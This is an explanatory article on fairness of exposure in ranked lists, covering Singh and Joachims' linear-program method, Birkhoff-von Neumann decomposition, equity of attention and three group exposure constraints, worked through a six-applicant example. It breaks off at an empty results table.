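# Fairness of exposure in rankings (Singh and Joachims, 2018) and what it implies for pairwise fairness

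## Why sorting by relevance can treat groups unequally

Fairness of exposure is a standard for judging ranked lists, such as search results or a shortlist of job applicants, by how much of the users' attention each group on the list receives. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) presents this standard and a method for computing the most useful list that satisfies a chosen rule about attention. Pairwise fairness is another family of standards, based on how often the system ranks an item from one group above an item from another. Both respond to the steep drop in attention from the top of a list to the bottom, which can turn a tiny difference in merit between two groups into a large difference in how many people look at them.

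### Relevance and the Probability Ranking Principle

A ranking system orders a set of items in response to a query. The query may be a few words in a search box or an employer's description of a vacancy, and the items may be web pages, products, news stories or people. Usually the system gives each item a score and sorts by it. Here the score is relevance, the probability that a user who issues the query finds the item useful. If an applicant has a relevance of 0.77, then 77% of the employers who issue that query would find the applicant relevant. Singh and Joachims also call this number utility, and they treat it as known. Real systems have to estimate it, typically with machine learning, and the estimates can themselves be biased.

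Sorting items from most to least relevant is called the Probability Ranking Principle. Robertson (1977) worked out when the principle holds, in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* (IR is information retrieval, the study of search systems). He credited W. S. Cooper with the idea, according to C. J. van Rijsbergen's textbook chapter *Probabilistic Retrieval*, though M. E. Maron had already claimed in 1964 that this ordering was optimal.

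Sorting by relevance produces the most useful list when fewer users look at each lower rank. Let v(j), the position weight of rank j, be the share of users who look at that rank. An item of relevance u at rank j is useful to a share u × v(j) of users, since a user must both look at the item and find it relevant. The list's usefulness is the sum of these products. If an item with relevance a is at rank i, above an item with a higher relevance b at rank j, swapping them changes the sum by (b − a) × (v(i) − v(j)). Both factors are positive, because b is larger than a and more users look at rank i than at rank j, so the swap makes the list more useful. Every list that is out of relevance order contains such a pair and can therefore be improved.

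The argument requires each item's relevance to be independent of the others, and Robertson showed that the principle can fail when it isn't. For example, someone who has read one report of an event gains little from a second, nearly identical one. The more important limitation for fairness is that the total includes only what users gain. This does no harm when the items are library books, but Castillo points out in *Fairness and Transparency in Ranking* that search systems now rank people as well as serve them, and that a person's place in the list can affect their career and income.

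### How attention falls with rank

Users tend to look at and click on higher-ranked items regardless of their relevance, which researchers call position bias. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, recorded the eye movements of Cornell students using Google to answer ten set questions. The students looked at the top two results almost equally often. Their attention dropped after the second result and again around rank six or seven, where they had to scroll.

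The first result also got far more clicks than the second, though students looked at the two about equally often. Google might simply have put the better page first, so the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some of the students. In 36 of the swapped lists, human judges rated the second result as more relevant, yet students clicked only the first in ten of these cases and only the second in seven. The swapped condition had just five students, so the exact proportions mean little, but the pattern is hard to explain without some trust in rank itself. Such trust can be reasonable, since a perfectly rational user in the model of *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026) takes a high rank as evidence of relevance and acts on it.

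In their examples, Singh and Joachims take position weights from discounted cumulative gain, a common measure of search quality. The weight of position j is v(j) = 1/log2(1+j), so the first six weights are 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36.

These numbers are a convention. The eye-tracking study found nearly equal attention at the top two ranks, but the formula drops by more than a third between them. Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, altered the rankings of a major search engine and found that a simple decay of attention by rank fitted the clicks poorly. A "cascade" model, in which users read from the top and leave at the first worthwhile result, fitted better for the early ranks. In this model, the number of people who reach rank 4 depends on which results are at ranks 1 to 3, and a fixed list of weights can't express that.

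Fixed weights are still in use. *Equity vs. Equality* (2026) assumes that rank alone determines whether a user looks at an item, and gives zero weight to anything past a cut-off. The model fits some screens badly. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (2026) examined carousels, which are pages made of rows that scroll sideways. In two of the columns, users were more likely to click an item they had looked at if it was in the top row than if it was in the sixth. The product u × v(j) does not allow for position to matter after the user has seen the item. Singh and Joachims allow measured weights in place of the formula, and their method does not depend on the logarithm.

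### Six job applicants

Suppose a website shows employers six applicants for a software engineering job, three men and three women. The women are very slightly less relevant. Sorting by relevance gives this list:

| Rank | Applicant | Relevance | Position weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.82 | 1 |
| 2 | Man | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.78 | 0.39 |
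| 6 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.36 |

The men's average position weight is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39, about 45% lower. The average relevance is 0.81 for the men and 0.78 for the women, a gap of 0.03.

The example comes from Singh and Joachims, who print relevances one or two hundredths lower in two places; the table uses the values that reproduce their published results. They also write that the women get "30% less exposure", a figure that probably comes from the absolute difference between the two averages, 0.32. The proportional difference, 45%, is safer to quote because it does not depend on the base of the logarithm, which Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022) note in *Fairness in Ranking* is open to choice. Using natural logarithms multiplies every weight by 1.44 and widens the absolute gap to 0.46, but the women still get 45% less exposure.

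The sorted list is the best one for employers, but by a margin that few of them could notice. Its usefulness is 2.647, and swapping the third man with the first woman lowers that by 0.0007. Even putting all three women above all three men would lower it by only about 1%, and would give the women the entire advantage in attention that the men have now.

It is also unclear whether the women's lower relevance reflects anything about the women. Singh and Joachims note in a footnote that a gap of this size could arise if 3% of employers were biased against women. They set that problem aside and take the relevances as given.

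Singh and Joachims have two other motives, which concern image search and speech. Someone who searches for pictures of a "CEO" may take the results as a sample of what chief executives look like. If the pictures of men are all slightly more relevant than the pictures of women, sorting by relevance puts only men at the top, even when users' judgements of relevance match the true proportions of men and women in the job. As for speech, a writer can publish anything online, but whether it reaches the people who would want to read it depends largely on search engines. In the policy debate over "search neutrality", many argue that search engines should rank by relevance and nothing else. Singh and Joachims ask whether ranking by relevance has to mean the Probability Ranking Principle, or whether a list could respect relevance and still spread attention more evenly.

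### Definitions from classification

Computer scientists had already worked out definitions of fairness for classification, where a system makes a yes-or-no decision about each person, such as whether to grant a loan. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the same rate of favourable decisions in every group. Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), requires equal rates only among people who merit the favourable decision, such as borrowers who would repay. A perfectly accurate classifier always satisfies equal opportunity but usually violates demographic parity, because groups rarely have exactly the same share of deserving members.

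Both are forms of group fairness, which compares averages. Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) formalized this for randomized classifiers by requiring that two people's chances of each outcome differ no more than the people do, on an agreed measure of similarity for the task. They also showed that statistical parity can hold while individuals get a blatantly unfair result. For instance, a firm could meet its quota by deliberately picking the wrong members of the protected group. Their own proposal is weak in that it depends on a similarity measure, which they admit is hard to find.

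*On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) cites Arneson's objection that equality of opportunity cannot deal with stunted ambition, because people who have learned to aim low never enter the comparison.

None of this carries over directly to rankings, because a ranking assigns higher and lower places rather than a favourable or unfavourable decision. Yang and Stoyanovich (2016) note in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs* that a place in the top five is at least as good as one in the top ten, which is at least as good as one in the top twenty. The obvious fix is to pick a cut-off k, treat the top k places as the favourable outcome, and count each group's members among them.

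### Counting group members in the top k

The simplest measure is the difference between the fractions of each group that make the top k. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) still uses it. For the six applicants with k = 3, all of the men and none of the women make the top 3, so the score is −1. Replacing one of those men with a woman changes the score to −1/3. The score is the same whether she is at rank 1, with a weight of 1, or at rank 3, with a weight of 0.50.

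That is a serious gap, as three possible lists show:

| Order, top to bottom | Women in top three | Men's average weight | Women's average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| M M M W W W | 0 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| M M W M W W | 1 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| W M M M W W | 1 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

The second and third lists have the same count, but men get much more attention than women in one and much less in the other.

*Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (2020) makes the same criticism of simple shares and credits Yang and Stoyanovich with a partial fix. Their measure compares the protected group's share of the top 10, top 20, top 30 and so on with its share of the whole population, giving more weight to the earlier cut-offs. On ProPublica's records of close to 7,000 criminal defendants, ranked by a score for the risk of reoffending, the measure was 0.44 for race and 0.15 for gender, where 0 is parity and 1 is the worst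 possible value. It uses the absolute value of the gap, so it doesn't show which group ranks higher. It also ignores the order within the first ten because the cut-offs are ten places apart, though finer cut-offs would help. For example, five women have an average position weight of 0.59 at ranks 1 to 5 and 0.32 at ranks 6 to 10, but the measure is the same in both cases.

Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, check every prefix of a ranking (the top one, the top two, the top three and so on). In results they collected from the job site XING, searches for "economist" and "copywriter" each returned one woman in the top ten, ranked first among the economists and seventh among the copywriters. Counting the women in the top ten cannot distinguish these lists. With a minimum share of 40%, the prefix test rejects the copywriter list at rank 5 and the economist list only at rank 9.

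However, the test is lenient enough that the sorted list of applicants, three men and then three women, passes. It rejects a prefix only if random draws at the minimum share would produce that few protected members, or fewer, at most 10% of the time. With a minimum share of one half, three draws include no women one time in eight, which is above the 10% threshold. The rule therefore doesn't require any women in the top three, and it requires only one in the top four, five or six.

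*Ranking with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi, 2017) lets whoever runs the system set a lower and an upper bound on the number of each group's members in the top k, for every k. Its algorithms then look for the most valuable list within those bounds. This is more flexible, and bounds that are tight enough at every rank can control position quite closely. But an optimiser meets a loose bound with the smallest loss of value it can. If the only rule for the six applicants is "at most two men in the top three", the best list is the second one in the table above, with the first woman at rank 3. The women's average weight rises from 0.39 to 0.41.

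Zehlike and colleagues and Celis and colleagues both use relevance to choose which members of a group to show and in what order, but not to decide how large the group's share should be. That share is based on the group's share of the population, a law (Spain requires at least 40% women among candidates in larger voting districts) or the operator's own policy. There may be good reasons for such a quota, and *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (2025) reports that the field still has no widely accepted definition of fairness in the top k. However, how much a quota reduces the list's usefulness varies greatly with the relevances of the people it covers. Requiring one woman in the top three reduces the list's usefulness to employers by about 0.03% when the women's relevances are 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77, but by about 2.7% when they are 0.09, 0.08 and 0.07.

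## Exposure, and how a ranking that meets an exposure rule is computed

A headcount of the top three gives a woman at rank 3 as much credit as a woman at rank 1. Singh and Joachims add up attention instead. An item's exposure is the position weight it receives on average, over all the orderings that the system may show:

Exposure(i) = P(i,1) × v(1) + P(i,2) × v(2) + ... + P(i,N) × v(N)

Here N is the number of items, P(i,j) is the probability that the system puts item i at rank j, and v(j) is the position weight of rank j. If the site shows every employer the same list, an applicant's exposure is the weight of her rank. If half of the employers see her at rank 1 and the other half at rank 4, her exposure is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.43, or about 0.72. *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (2026) still defines an item's expected exposure this way.

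The six position weights add up to 3.30 however the site orders the applicants, so one applicant can gain exposure only if others lose it.

### Why group exposure is an average

Singh and Joachims define a group's exposure as the average exposure of its members, because a total would depend heavily on the group's size. Suppose four men and two women apply, and both groups must have equal total exposure. Each group then needs 1.65, half of the 3.30 available across the six ranks. The women cannot reach that even if they hold ranks 1 and 2 in every list, because those ranks total only 1.63. With averages, equal exposure means 0.55 per person in both groups, and shuffling the list at random for each employer achieves this.

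Totals make more sense when a group is a company or an author who chose to supply more items. The *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (2021), from an annual US evaluation of search systems, credits an author with the total exposure of all their documents. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) note in *Equity of Attention* that adding up attention and relevance by brand gives bigger organisations more exposure, and they leave it to policy whether that is fair. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead score each seller or artist in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* by the average exposure of the items in their catalogue. They warn that two groups can have similar averages while a few members of each get most of the attention.

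A group's average exposure also depends on whom it is averaged over. Singh and Joachims divide the group's total exposure by the number of its members among the items being ranked. Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2022), in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, divide by the group's size in the whole population, including people who were not ranked. If thirty women applied and the site ranks only three of them, the second average is a tenth of the first. The first average cannot detect unfairness in the selection of whom to rank.

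### Why one ordering is too rigid

No single ordering gives the men and the women among the six applicants equal exposure. The closest possible lists put one group at ranks 1, 5 and 6 and the other at ranks 2, 3 and 4. The groups' average exposures are 0.58 and 0.52, so the group with the top place still gets 12% more. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, point out that even without groups, two equally relevant items cannot share a rank, so a fixed list always gives one more exposure than the other.

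Searching for the best acceptable list is also slow. Six items have 720 orderings, and twenty have about 2.4 billion billion.

Singh and Joachims deal with both difficulties by letting the system show different orderings to different users. A probabilistic ranking assigns a probability to each ordering, and the system draws one for each user. For example, the site could show half of the employers the sorted list, with the three men first, and the other half a list with the three women first. Both groups then have an exposure of 0.55. Average usefulness falls from 2.647 to 2.633, about half of one percent. Some other mixtures of orderings also equalise the groups' exposure, with a smaller loss of usefulness.

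Randomizing the ranking is one of several ways to spread exposure. *Learning to Re-rank with Constrained Meta-Optimal Transport* (2023) mentions scheduling as an alternative, such as showing certain groups at weekends.

### The rank-probability matrix

Moving to probabilistic rankings seems to make the search harder, since there is now a probability to choose for each of the 720 orderings. However, neither usefulness nor exposure depends on all of those numbers. Take an ordering r that the system shows with probability R(r). The average usefulness is the sum of R(r) × u(i) × v(rank of i in r) over all orderings and all items, where u(i) is the relevance of item i. Now collect the terms in which item i is at rank j. They all contain the same factor u(i) × v(j), and their probabilities add up to P(i,j). So

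average usefulness = sum over all i and j of u(i) × P(i,j) × v(j)

or u′Pv in matrix notation, where u is the column of relevances and v the column of position weights. Exposure needs only P and v by definition.

The table P has 36 entries for six applicants. Each row sums to 1 because each applicant gets exactly one rank, and each column sums to 1 because each rank goes to exactly one applicant. Mathematicians call such a table doubly stochastic.

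This shortcut works only if a rank's weight does not depend on which items are at the other ranks. The cascade model does not meet this condition, and the 2020 TREC track used a model of this kind.

### The linear program

Singh and Joachims can now state the whole problem in terms of P:

- maximise u′Pv
- with every row and every column of P summing to 1
- with every entry of P between 0 and 1
- and with f′Pg = h for each fairness rule.

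The objective and constraints are linear in the entries of P, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly and quickly. Without a fairness rule, the solution is the list sorted by relevance.

The expression f′Pg is the sum of f(i) × P(i,j) × g(j) over all items and ranks. The list f has one number per item and says whom the rule concerns, by group, relevance or both. The list g has one number per rank and says how much each rank counts. The number h is the value that the sum must have. Some rules for the six applicants look like this:

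| Rule | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women have equal group exposure | 1/3 for each man, −1/3 for each woman | The position weights | 0 |
| A woman is at rank 1 for half of the employers | 1 for each woman, 0 for each man | 1 for rank 1, otherwise 0 | 0.5 |
| The top three include 1.5 women on average | 1 for each woman, 0 for each man | 1 for ranks 1 to 3, otherwise 0 | 1.5 |
| The third woman has an exposure of 0.5 | 1 for her, 0 for everyone else | The position weights | 0.5 |

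The first row is the demographic parity constraint. The other two constraints that Singh and Joachims propose differ from it only in f, which in those constraints also includes relevance. The third row is a top-three quota that holds only on average, so a particular employer may still see a top three without women. A linear program can also include inequalities, so an operator could set a maximum gap instead of requiring exact equality. Some combinations of rules have no solution, such as the equal totals for four men and two women.

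The language cannot express a rule that depends on how two or more items are placed together in the same list, such as "at least one woman in the top three of every list" or "this woman above that man for half of the employers", because P records each item's placement separately.

Suppose there is a single rule about exposure, so that g is the list of position weights. By the standard theory of linear programs, there is a number λ for which the best fair ranking also maximises u′Pv + λf′Pv. This is the original problem without a fairness rule, except that item i has an adjusted relevance of u(i) + λf(i), so sorting by adjusted relevance solves it. The program in effect gives the items named in the rule a bonus or a penalty, sorts by the result, and randomises only where items tie. *Ranking with Multiple Objectives* (2024) finds the same structure when a ranking has two objectives. The best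 solution sorts by a weighted sum of two scores, and if it needs randomness, it mixes two orderings that differ only in the order of two neighbouring items.

Suppose there are three applicants to rank: the top two men, A and B, with relevances 0.82 and 0.81, and the top woman, C, with 0.79. The three position weights are 1, 0.63 and 0.50, which add up to 2.13. Suppose also that C must get a third of this total, 0.71. If the bonus added to C's relevance is under 0.02, she stays last and gets 0.50. Between 0.02 and 0.03, she passes B and gets 0.63, which is still too little. Above 0.03, she also passes A and gets 1, which is too much. The bonus must therefore be exactly 0.03, where A and C tie, and the system must mix the orderings A C B and C A B. If C is first with probability p, then p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.63 must equal 0.71, so p is 0.215.

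| | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.82) | 0.785 | 0.215 | 0 | 0.92 |
| B (0.81) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C (0.79) | 0.215 | 0.785 | 0 | 0.71 |

Usefulness falls from 1.726 to 1.721, or 0.3%. B is now always last, although he is more relevant than C. The rule only concerns C's exposure, so the program takes that exposure from wherever doing so reduces usefulness to users the least.

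### From the matrix back to orderings

A website has to show complete lists, but P contains only separate probabilities. Drawing a rank for each applicant from their own row would not work, because two applicants could draw the same rank. The website can instead draw a whole list at random, with chances that match every probability in P. This is always possible because of the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, which states that any table of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns all sum to 1 is a weighted average of orderings. The weights are the chances of drawing each ordering.

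In the small example the two orderings are easy to read off the table. A fuller one takes more work:

| | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The procedure is to choose any ordering whose cells are all above zero, give it a probability equal to the smallest of those cells, subtract that amount from each, and repeat until every cell in the table is zero. The ordering A B C uses the cells 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, so it gets a probability of 0.4. After the subtraction, B's cell for rank 2 is zero and every row and column sums to 0.6. Because these sums stay equal, a suitable ordering exists at every step until the whole table is zero. Each step reduces at least one more cell to zero, so the procedure must end.

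| Step | Ordering | Cells it uses, from rank 1 down | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C | 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | B A C | 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | A C B | 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | C A B | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | B C A | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 |

The probabilities sum to 1, and adding them up cell by cell gives back the original table. For instance, A is at rank 1 in the orderings from steps 1 and 3, whose probabilities add up to 0.5.

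Different choices during the decomposition can produce a different mixture. For example, showing A B C with probability 0.2, A C B with 0.3, B A C with 0.3 and C B A with 0.2 gives the same table. Usefulness and exposure are therefore the same under both mixtures, but A is above B for 70% of users under the first and 50% under the second. *Combinatorial Privacy* (2026) notes that a table with no zeros or ones has many decompositions, and that finding the one with the fewest orderings is computationally hard in general.

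Singh and Joachims cite a theorem that (N − 1)² + 1 orderings are always enough for N items, which is 5 for three items, 26 for six and 9,802 for a hundred. The optimum usually needs far fewer. With one fairness rule, there is always a best solution that mixes at most two orderings, and each further rule adds at most one more.

Finally, the system draws an ordering at random, using the probabilities from the decomposition, and shows it to the user. Singh and Joachims recommend tying the draw to the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a search sees the same list.

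The method becomes slow for long lists. In *Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings*, Kletti, Renders and Loiseau (2022) estimate that the linear program's running time is on the order of N⁵, so doubling the number of items multiplies it by 32. In their tests on a laptop, the decomposition was even slower, taking about 70 seconds for 100 items. Their own method avoids the matrix and, if an operator already knows how much exposure each item should get, uses just those N targets. The targets are achievable exactly when their total equals the total of the position weights and, for every k, the k largest targets add up to no more than the k largest weights. The algorithm then needs at most N orderings to meet them. On queries from the TREC track, it found the fairest solution in 0.0014 seconds on average, compared with 0.086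 for the linear program. However, this comparison is for targets set item by item, and a rule about group averages does not determine the individual targets.

Kletti and colleagues also replace the random draw with a schedule. If two orderings should each appear half of the time, ten random draws split five–five only about a quarter of the time, whereas alternating the orderings always gives that split. The schedule extends alternation to unequal probabilities, and it reached the target exposure in fewer rankings than random sampling did.

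Many sites show only the first few of their items. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) adapts the decomposition to such lists by adding one column to the table for all the items the site leaves out. *Fast solution to the fair ranking problem using the Sinkhorn algorithm* (2024) uses a similar dummy position. Solving a linear program and then decomposing the result remains the standard method, and *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) presents it as the usual way to add exposure rules to recommendations.

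### What the method guarantees and what it assumes

Given the relevances, the position weights and the rules, no mixture of orderings that obeys the rules is more useful on average than the computed probabilistic ranking. The rules hold only in expectation over many draws, so a single list may break them badly.

The method needs correct relevances, but a real system can only estimate them. Under a rule that ignores relevance, such as equal group exposure, a wrong estimate makes the ranking less useful but doesn't change how exposure is divided between the groups. The estimates also enter f when the rule makes exposure depend on relevance, so a system that underrates women gives them too little exposure while appearing to meet the rule exactly.

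The position weights matter in a similar way. In the example with A, B and C, suppose that users look at the top two ranks equally often, as the students in the eye-tracking study nearly did, so that the true weights are 1, 1 and 0.50. C is always at rank 1 or 2, so her exposure is 1, well above 0.83, which is now a third of the total. Some mixtures still work when the assumed weights are wrong. Showing the men first to half of the employers and the women first to the other half gives the groups equal exposure under any weights, because each group holds every rank half of the time.

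Finally, the program handles each query separately, with its own matrix, so exposure from one search never makes up for a shortage in another. The exposure applicants actually receive also approaches the average only if the query is repeated. If only one employer ever issues a query, that employer sees one ordering, and the applicants get whatever exposure it happens to give them.

### Equity of attention

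Biega and colleagues independently developed a similar standard for individuals in the same year, called equity of attention. Over a series of rankings, the total attention each person receives, divided by their total relevance, should be the same for everyone. Biega and colleagues scale attention and relevance so that each sums to 1 in every ranking, and measure unfairness by adding up the gaps between the two across all people.

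The system tracks each person's share of the attention and of the relevance, and reorders the next list to reduce the gap between the two, without a lottery. Suppose the first employer sees the six applicants sorted by relevance. The first man then has 30% of the attention and 17% of the relevance, and the third woman has 11% of the attention and 16% of the relevance. Biega and colleagues test a simple rule that ranks people by how much attention they are owed. Here it would show the second employer the first list in reverse.

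Their main method controls quality more carefully. For every person and rank, a variable is 1 if the person takes that rank and 0 otherwise, and it is weighted by the gap the person would then have. The program finds the list with the smallest total gap that keeps at least a chosen share of the sorted list's quality. Zehlike and colleagues describe this as the mirror image of Singh and Joachims's method, which fixes the fairness rule and maximises usefulness. They also call both methods integer programs, but Singh and Joachims use a linear program, which is much easier to solve. They can do so because the entries of P can be fractions. The variables in the main method must be 0 or 1 because it has to produce an actual list for the next user.

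Biega and colleagues tested the method on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guests' ratings as the measure of relevance. When only the top place received attention and the site repeated the sorted list, unfairness grew linearly. With no limit on the loss of quality, rearranging the list brought unfairness back to nearly zero about once every n rankings, where n is the number of listings (1,728 in Geneva). This was easier because the ratings were close together. On artificial data where relevance fell exponentially from one person to the next, the method could only return the sorted list if it had to keep at least half of the quality. The integer program was also too slow for thousands of listings, so they rearranged only 100 candidates at a time, and in some runs this made unfairness start growing again.

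Kletti and colleagues tested a simpler version of the same idea, a controller that adds a small bonus to the relevance of any item that has fallen behind its target. On two datasets, its results were almost indistinguishable from the exact optimum, and it approached the target faster than any other method they compared.

Fairness to individuals in this sense implies fairness to groups, because if attention is proportional to relevance for each person, it is also proportional for any group of people. Singh and Joachims reply that their framework also covers individuals, as groups of one. That is correct, but it leaves the program with nothing to optimise. For the six applicants, if exposure must be proportional to each person's relevance and must total 3.30, all six exposures are determined, and so is the usefulness, which is 2.628. A random shuffle gives 2.627. When relevances are this close,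 individual proportionality is nearly the same as ignoring relevance, whereas a group rule still allows the most relevant applicants in each group to be ranked higher.

One of the three constraints in Singh and Joachims's published paper makes group exposure proportional to average relevance. This does not fit the description by Biega and colleagues, who say that Singh and Joachims seek equal exposure rather than exposure in proportion to merit.

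The two methods differ most when people appear in more than one kind of search. Biega and colleagues add up the attention each person receives across all queries, so an applicant can make up in one search for what she missed in another. This suits someone who appears in many rare searches, none of which is frequent enough for a lottery to average out. However, Diaz and colleagues object that the system might make up for missed attention in the wrong searches, and *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) raises the same problem. For example, a software engineer who has received too little attention could get the rest from employers looking for an accountant, few of whom would want to hire her. The quality requirement limits how often the system can do this, but it applies to the list as a whole, so the system can still move one poorly matched person up.

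## Three rules for dividing exposure between groups

The linear program finds the most useful ranking under a given exposure rule, but someone has to choose the rule. Singh and Joachims examine three, which they call demographic parity, disparate treatment and disparate impact. The rules differ only in f, the list in the program that contains one number for each item.

| Constraint | What must be the same for both groups | f for an item in the first group |
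|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Group exposure | 1/n |
| Disparate treatment | Group exposure divided by average relevance | 1/(n × U) |
| Disparate impact | Expected click rate divided by average relevance | u/(n × U) |

Here n is the number of items in the group, U is the group's average relevance and u is the item's own relevance. Items in the second group get the same expression with a minus sign. For the six applicants the numbers are:

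| Applicant | Demographic parity | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 0.82 | 0.333 | 0.412 | 0.337 |
| Man, 0.81 | 0.333 | 0.412 | 0.333 |
| Man, 0.80 | 0.333 | 0.412 | 0.329 |
| Woman, 0.79 | −0.333 | −0.427 | −0.338 |
| Woman, 0.78 | −0.333 | −0.427 | −0.333 |
| Woman, 0.77 | −0.333 | −0.427 | −0.329 |

Singh and Joachims try each rule on the applicants and on a sample from the Yow dataset, a collection of readers' feedback on news articles. The sample has 25 articles on the topic "people". The groups are the two news sources, with 15 articles from one and 10 from the other. An article's relevance is its average rating on a scale of 1 to 5, divided by 5, with a little random noise added to break ties.

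Singh and Joachims measure usefulness as discounted cumulative gain (DCG) with natural logarithms, so their DCG values are 1.44 times the base-2 values. The sorted list of applicants has a DCG of 3.8193 on this scale. The exposures below still use base 2.

### Demographic parity: equal exposure

The demographic parity constraint is Exposure(men) = Exposure(women). The rule itself ignores relevance.

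The moral case for this rule usually starts from doubt about the relevance scores. Zehlike and colleagues connect the rule with the worldview "we're all equal", which holds that the groups do not differ in true merit, so any measured gap comes from biased measurement or earlier disadvantage. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega, 2023) describes the goal as letting all groups realise their potential equally well. If the women's scores are 0.03 lower only because 3% of employers are prejudiced, the gap is no reason to give the women less exposure.

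One best ranking for the applicants alternates men and women. Half of the employers see M W M W M W and the other half see W M W M W M, with the men and the women each in order of relevance. Both groups then have an exposure of 0.55. A bonus of 0.03 per woman produces this by tying each woman with the man of the same rank within his group. DCG falls by 0.4% to 3.8031, slightly less than it would if half of the employers saw all the men first and the other half saw all the women first.

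On the news data, sorting by relevance puts the first article from the smaller source at rank 5. Under demographic parity, it moves up to rank 1 or 2. The best fair ranking is almost a single fixed list, with randomness only near the top.

An operator who wants one fixed list can allow some inequality. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) tests a method that merges several voters' rankings into one and swaps candidates until the less exposed group has at least 95% of the other group's exposure. The resulting lists averaged 96% to 97%. With six applicants, no single list can meet the 95% threshold, because the most equal one reaches only 90%.

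### Disparate treatment: exposure in proportion to relevance

The disparate treatment constraint is

Exposure(men) / U(men) = Exposure(women) / U(women)

Under this rule, each group's exposure should be proportional to its average relevance. The men's average relevance is 0.81 and the women's is 0.78, so the men should get 0.81/0.78, or 1.038 times, the women's exposure. Singh and Joachims propose this rule to address the problem with the sorted list, and also the "CEO" image search, where it might show more accurately who holds the job.

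The rule treats the relevance scores as accurate. Zehlike and colleagues call this worldview "what you see is what you get" and match it with formal equality of opportunity, under which people compete on their measured qualifications. The rule corrects the distortion that the ranked layout adds, but not any bias already in the scores.

To measure violations, Singh and Joachims divide the left side of the equation by the right. This treatment ratio is 1 in a fair ranking and above 1 when the first group gets more exposure per unit of relevance. Under sorting, the men have 0.710/0.391 = 1.816 times the women's exposure, and multiplying by 0.78/0.81 gives a treatment ratio of 1.7483. The fair ranking can use the same two alternating lists as before, but with 57% of employers seeing the list that starts with a man and 43% the list that starts with a woman. Singh and Joachims print a mixture of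 three orderings, but two are enough. DCG is 3.8044, slightly better than under demographic parity because less exposure has to move from the men to the women.

For the news articles, sorting by relevance already almost satisfied the rule, and imposing it barely changed DCG. That result depends on how ratings are converted to relevances. If one source averages four stars and the other three, dividing by five gives relevances in the ratio 4 to 3. But if one star counts as zero relevance, the ratio is 3 to 2, and the first source deserves a larger share of the exposure. Schumacher and colleagues list insensitivity to such changes of scale among the properties they want in a fairness measure. Doubling every relevance leaves the treatment ratio unchanged, but adding the same amount to each changes it. The rule therefore needs a scale with a meaningful zero, such as probability of relevance, and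 star ratings arguably don't have one.

Zehlike and colleagues point out that, because the rule averages relevance within each group, it can push down a strong candidate who belongs to a weak group. Suppose the women's relevances were 0.90, 0.45 and 0.45, and the men's were unchanged. The best applicant is now a woman, but the women's average is only 0.60, so the men must get 1.35 times the women's exposure. The most useful ranking that achieves this puts the best applicant first for only 9% of employers, compared with 75% under demographic parity.

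### Disparate impact: clicks in proportion to relevance

Exposure matters to an applicant mainly because it can lead to something, such as a click on her profile. Singh and Joachims therefore propose a third rule about the expected click rate. They assume that a user clicks an item exactly when the user looks at it and finds it relevant, so the chance of a click on item i is Exposure(i) × u(i). A group's click rate, CTR, is the average of this product over its members, and the disparate impact constraint is

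CTR(men) / U(men) = CTR(women) / U(women)

When candidates are sorted by relevance, the men's click rate is 0.577 and the women's is 0.305. Dividing each rate by the group's average relevance gives 0.712 for men and 0.392 for women, so the impact ratio, defined like the treatment ratio, is 1.82.

The rule is easier to understand after a little algebra. The group's size cancels from the top and bottom of each side, which leaves

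sum of u(i) × Exposure(i) / sum of u(i)

The disparate impact constraint requires both groups to have the same average exposure, where each member's exposure is weighted by its relevance.

When the members of a group are about equally relevant, the weights make little difference, and the rule is nearly the same as demographic parity. The applicants show this clearly. Their f values under disparate impact are all within 0.005 of those under demographic parity. In the best ranking, the first man and the first woman compete for the top place, which she gets for 63% of employers, and the other four always follow in the order M W M W. The men's exposure is 0.551 and the women's is 0.550. Here are the results of all three rules, with the figures that Singh and Joachims give only in plots recomputed from the relevances:

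| Ranking | Men's exposure | Women's exposure | Treatment ratio | Impact ratio | DCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
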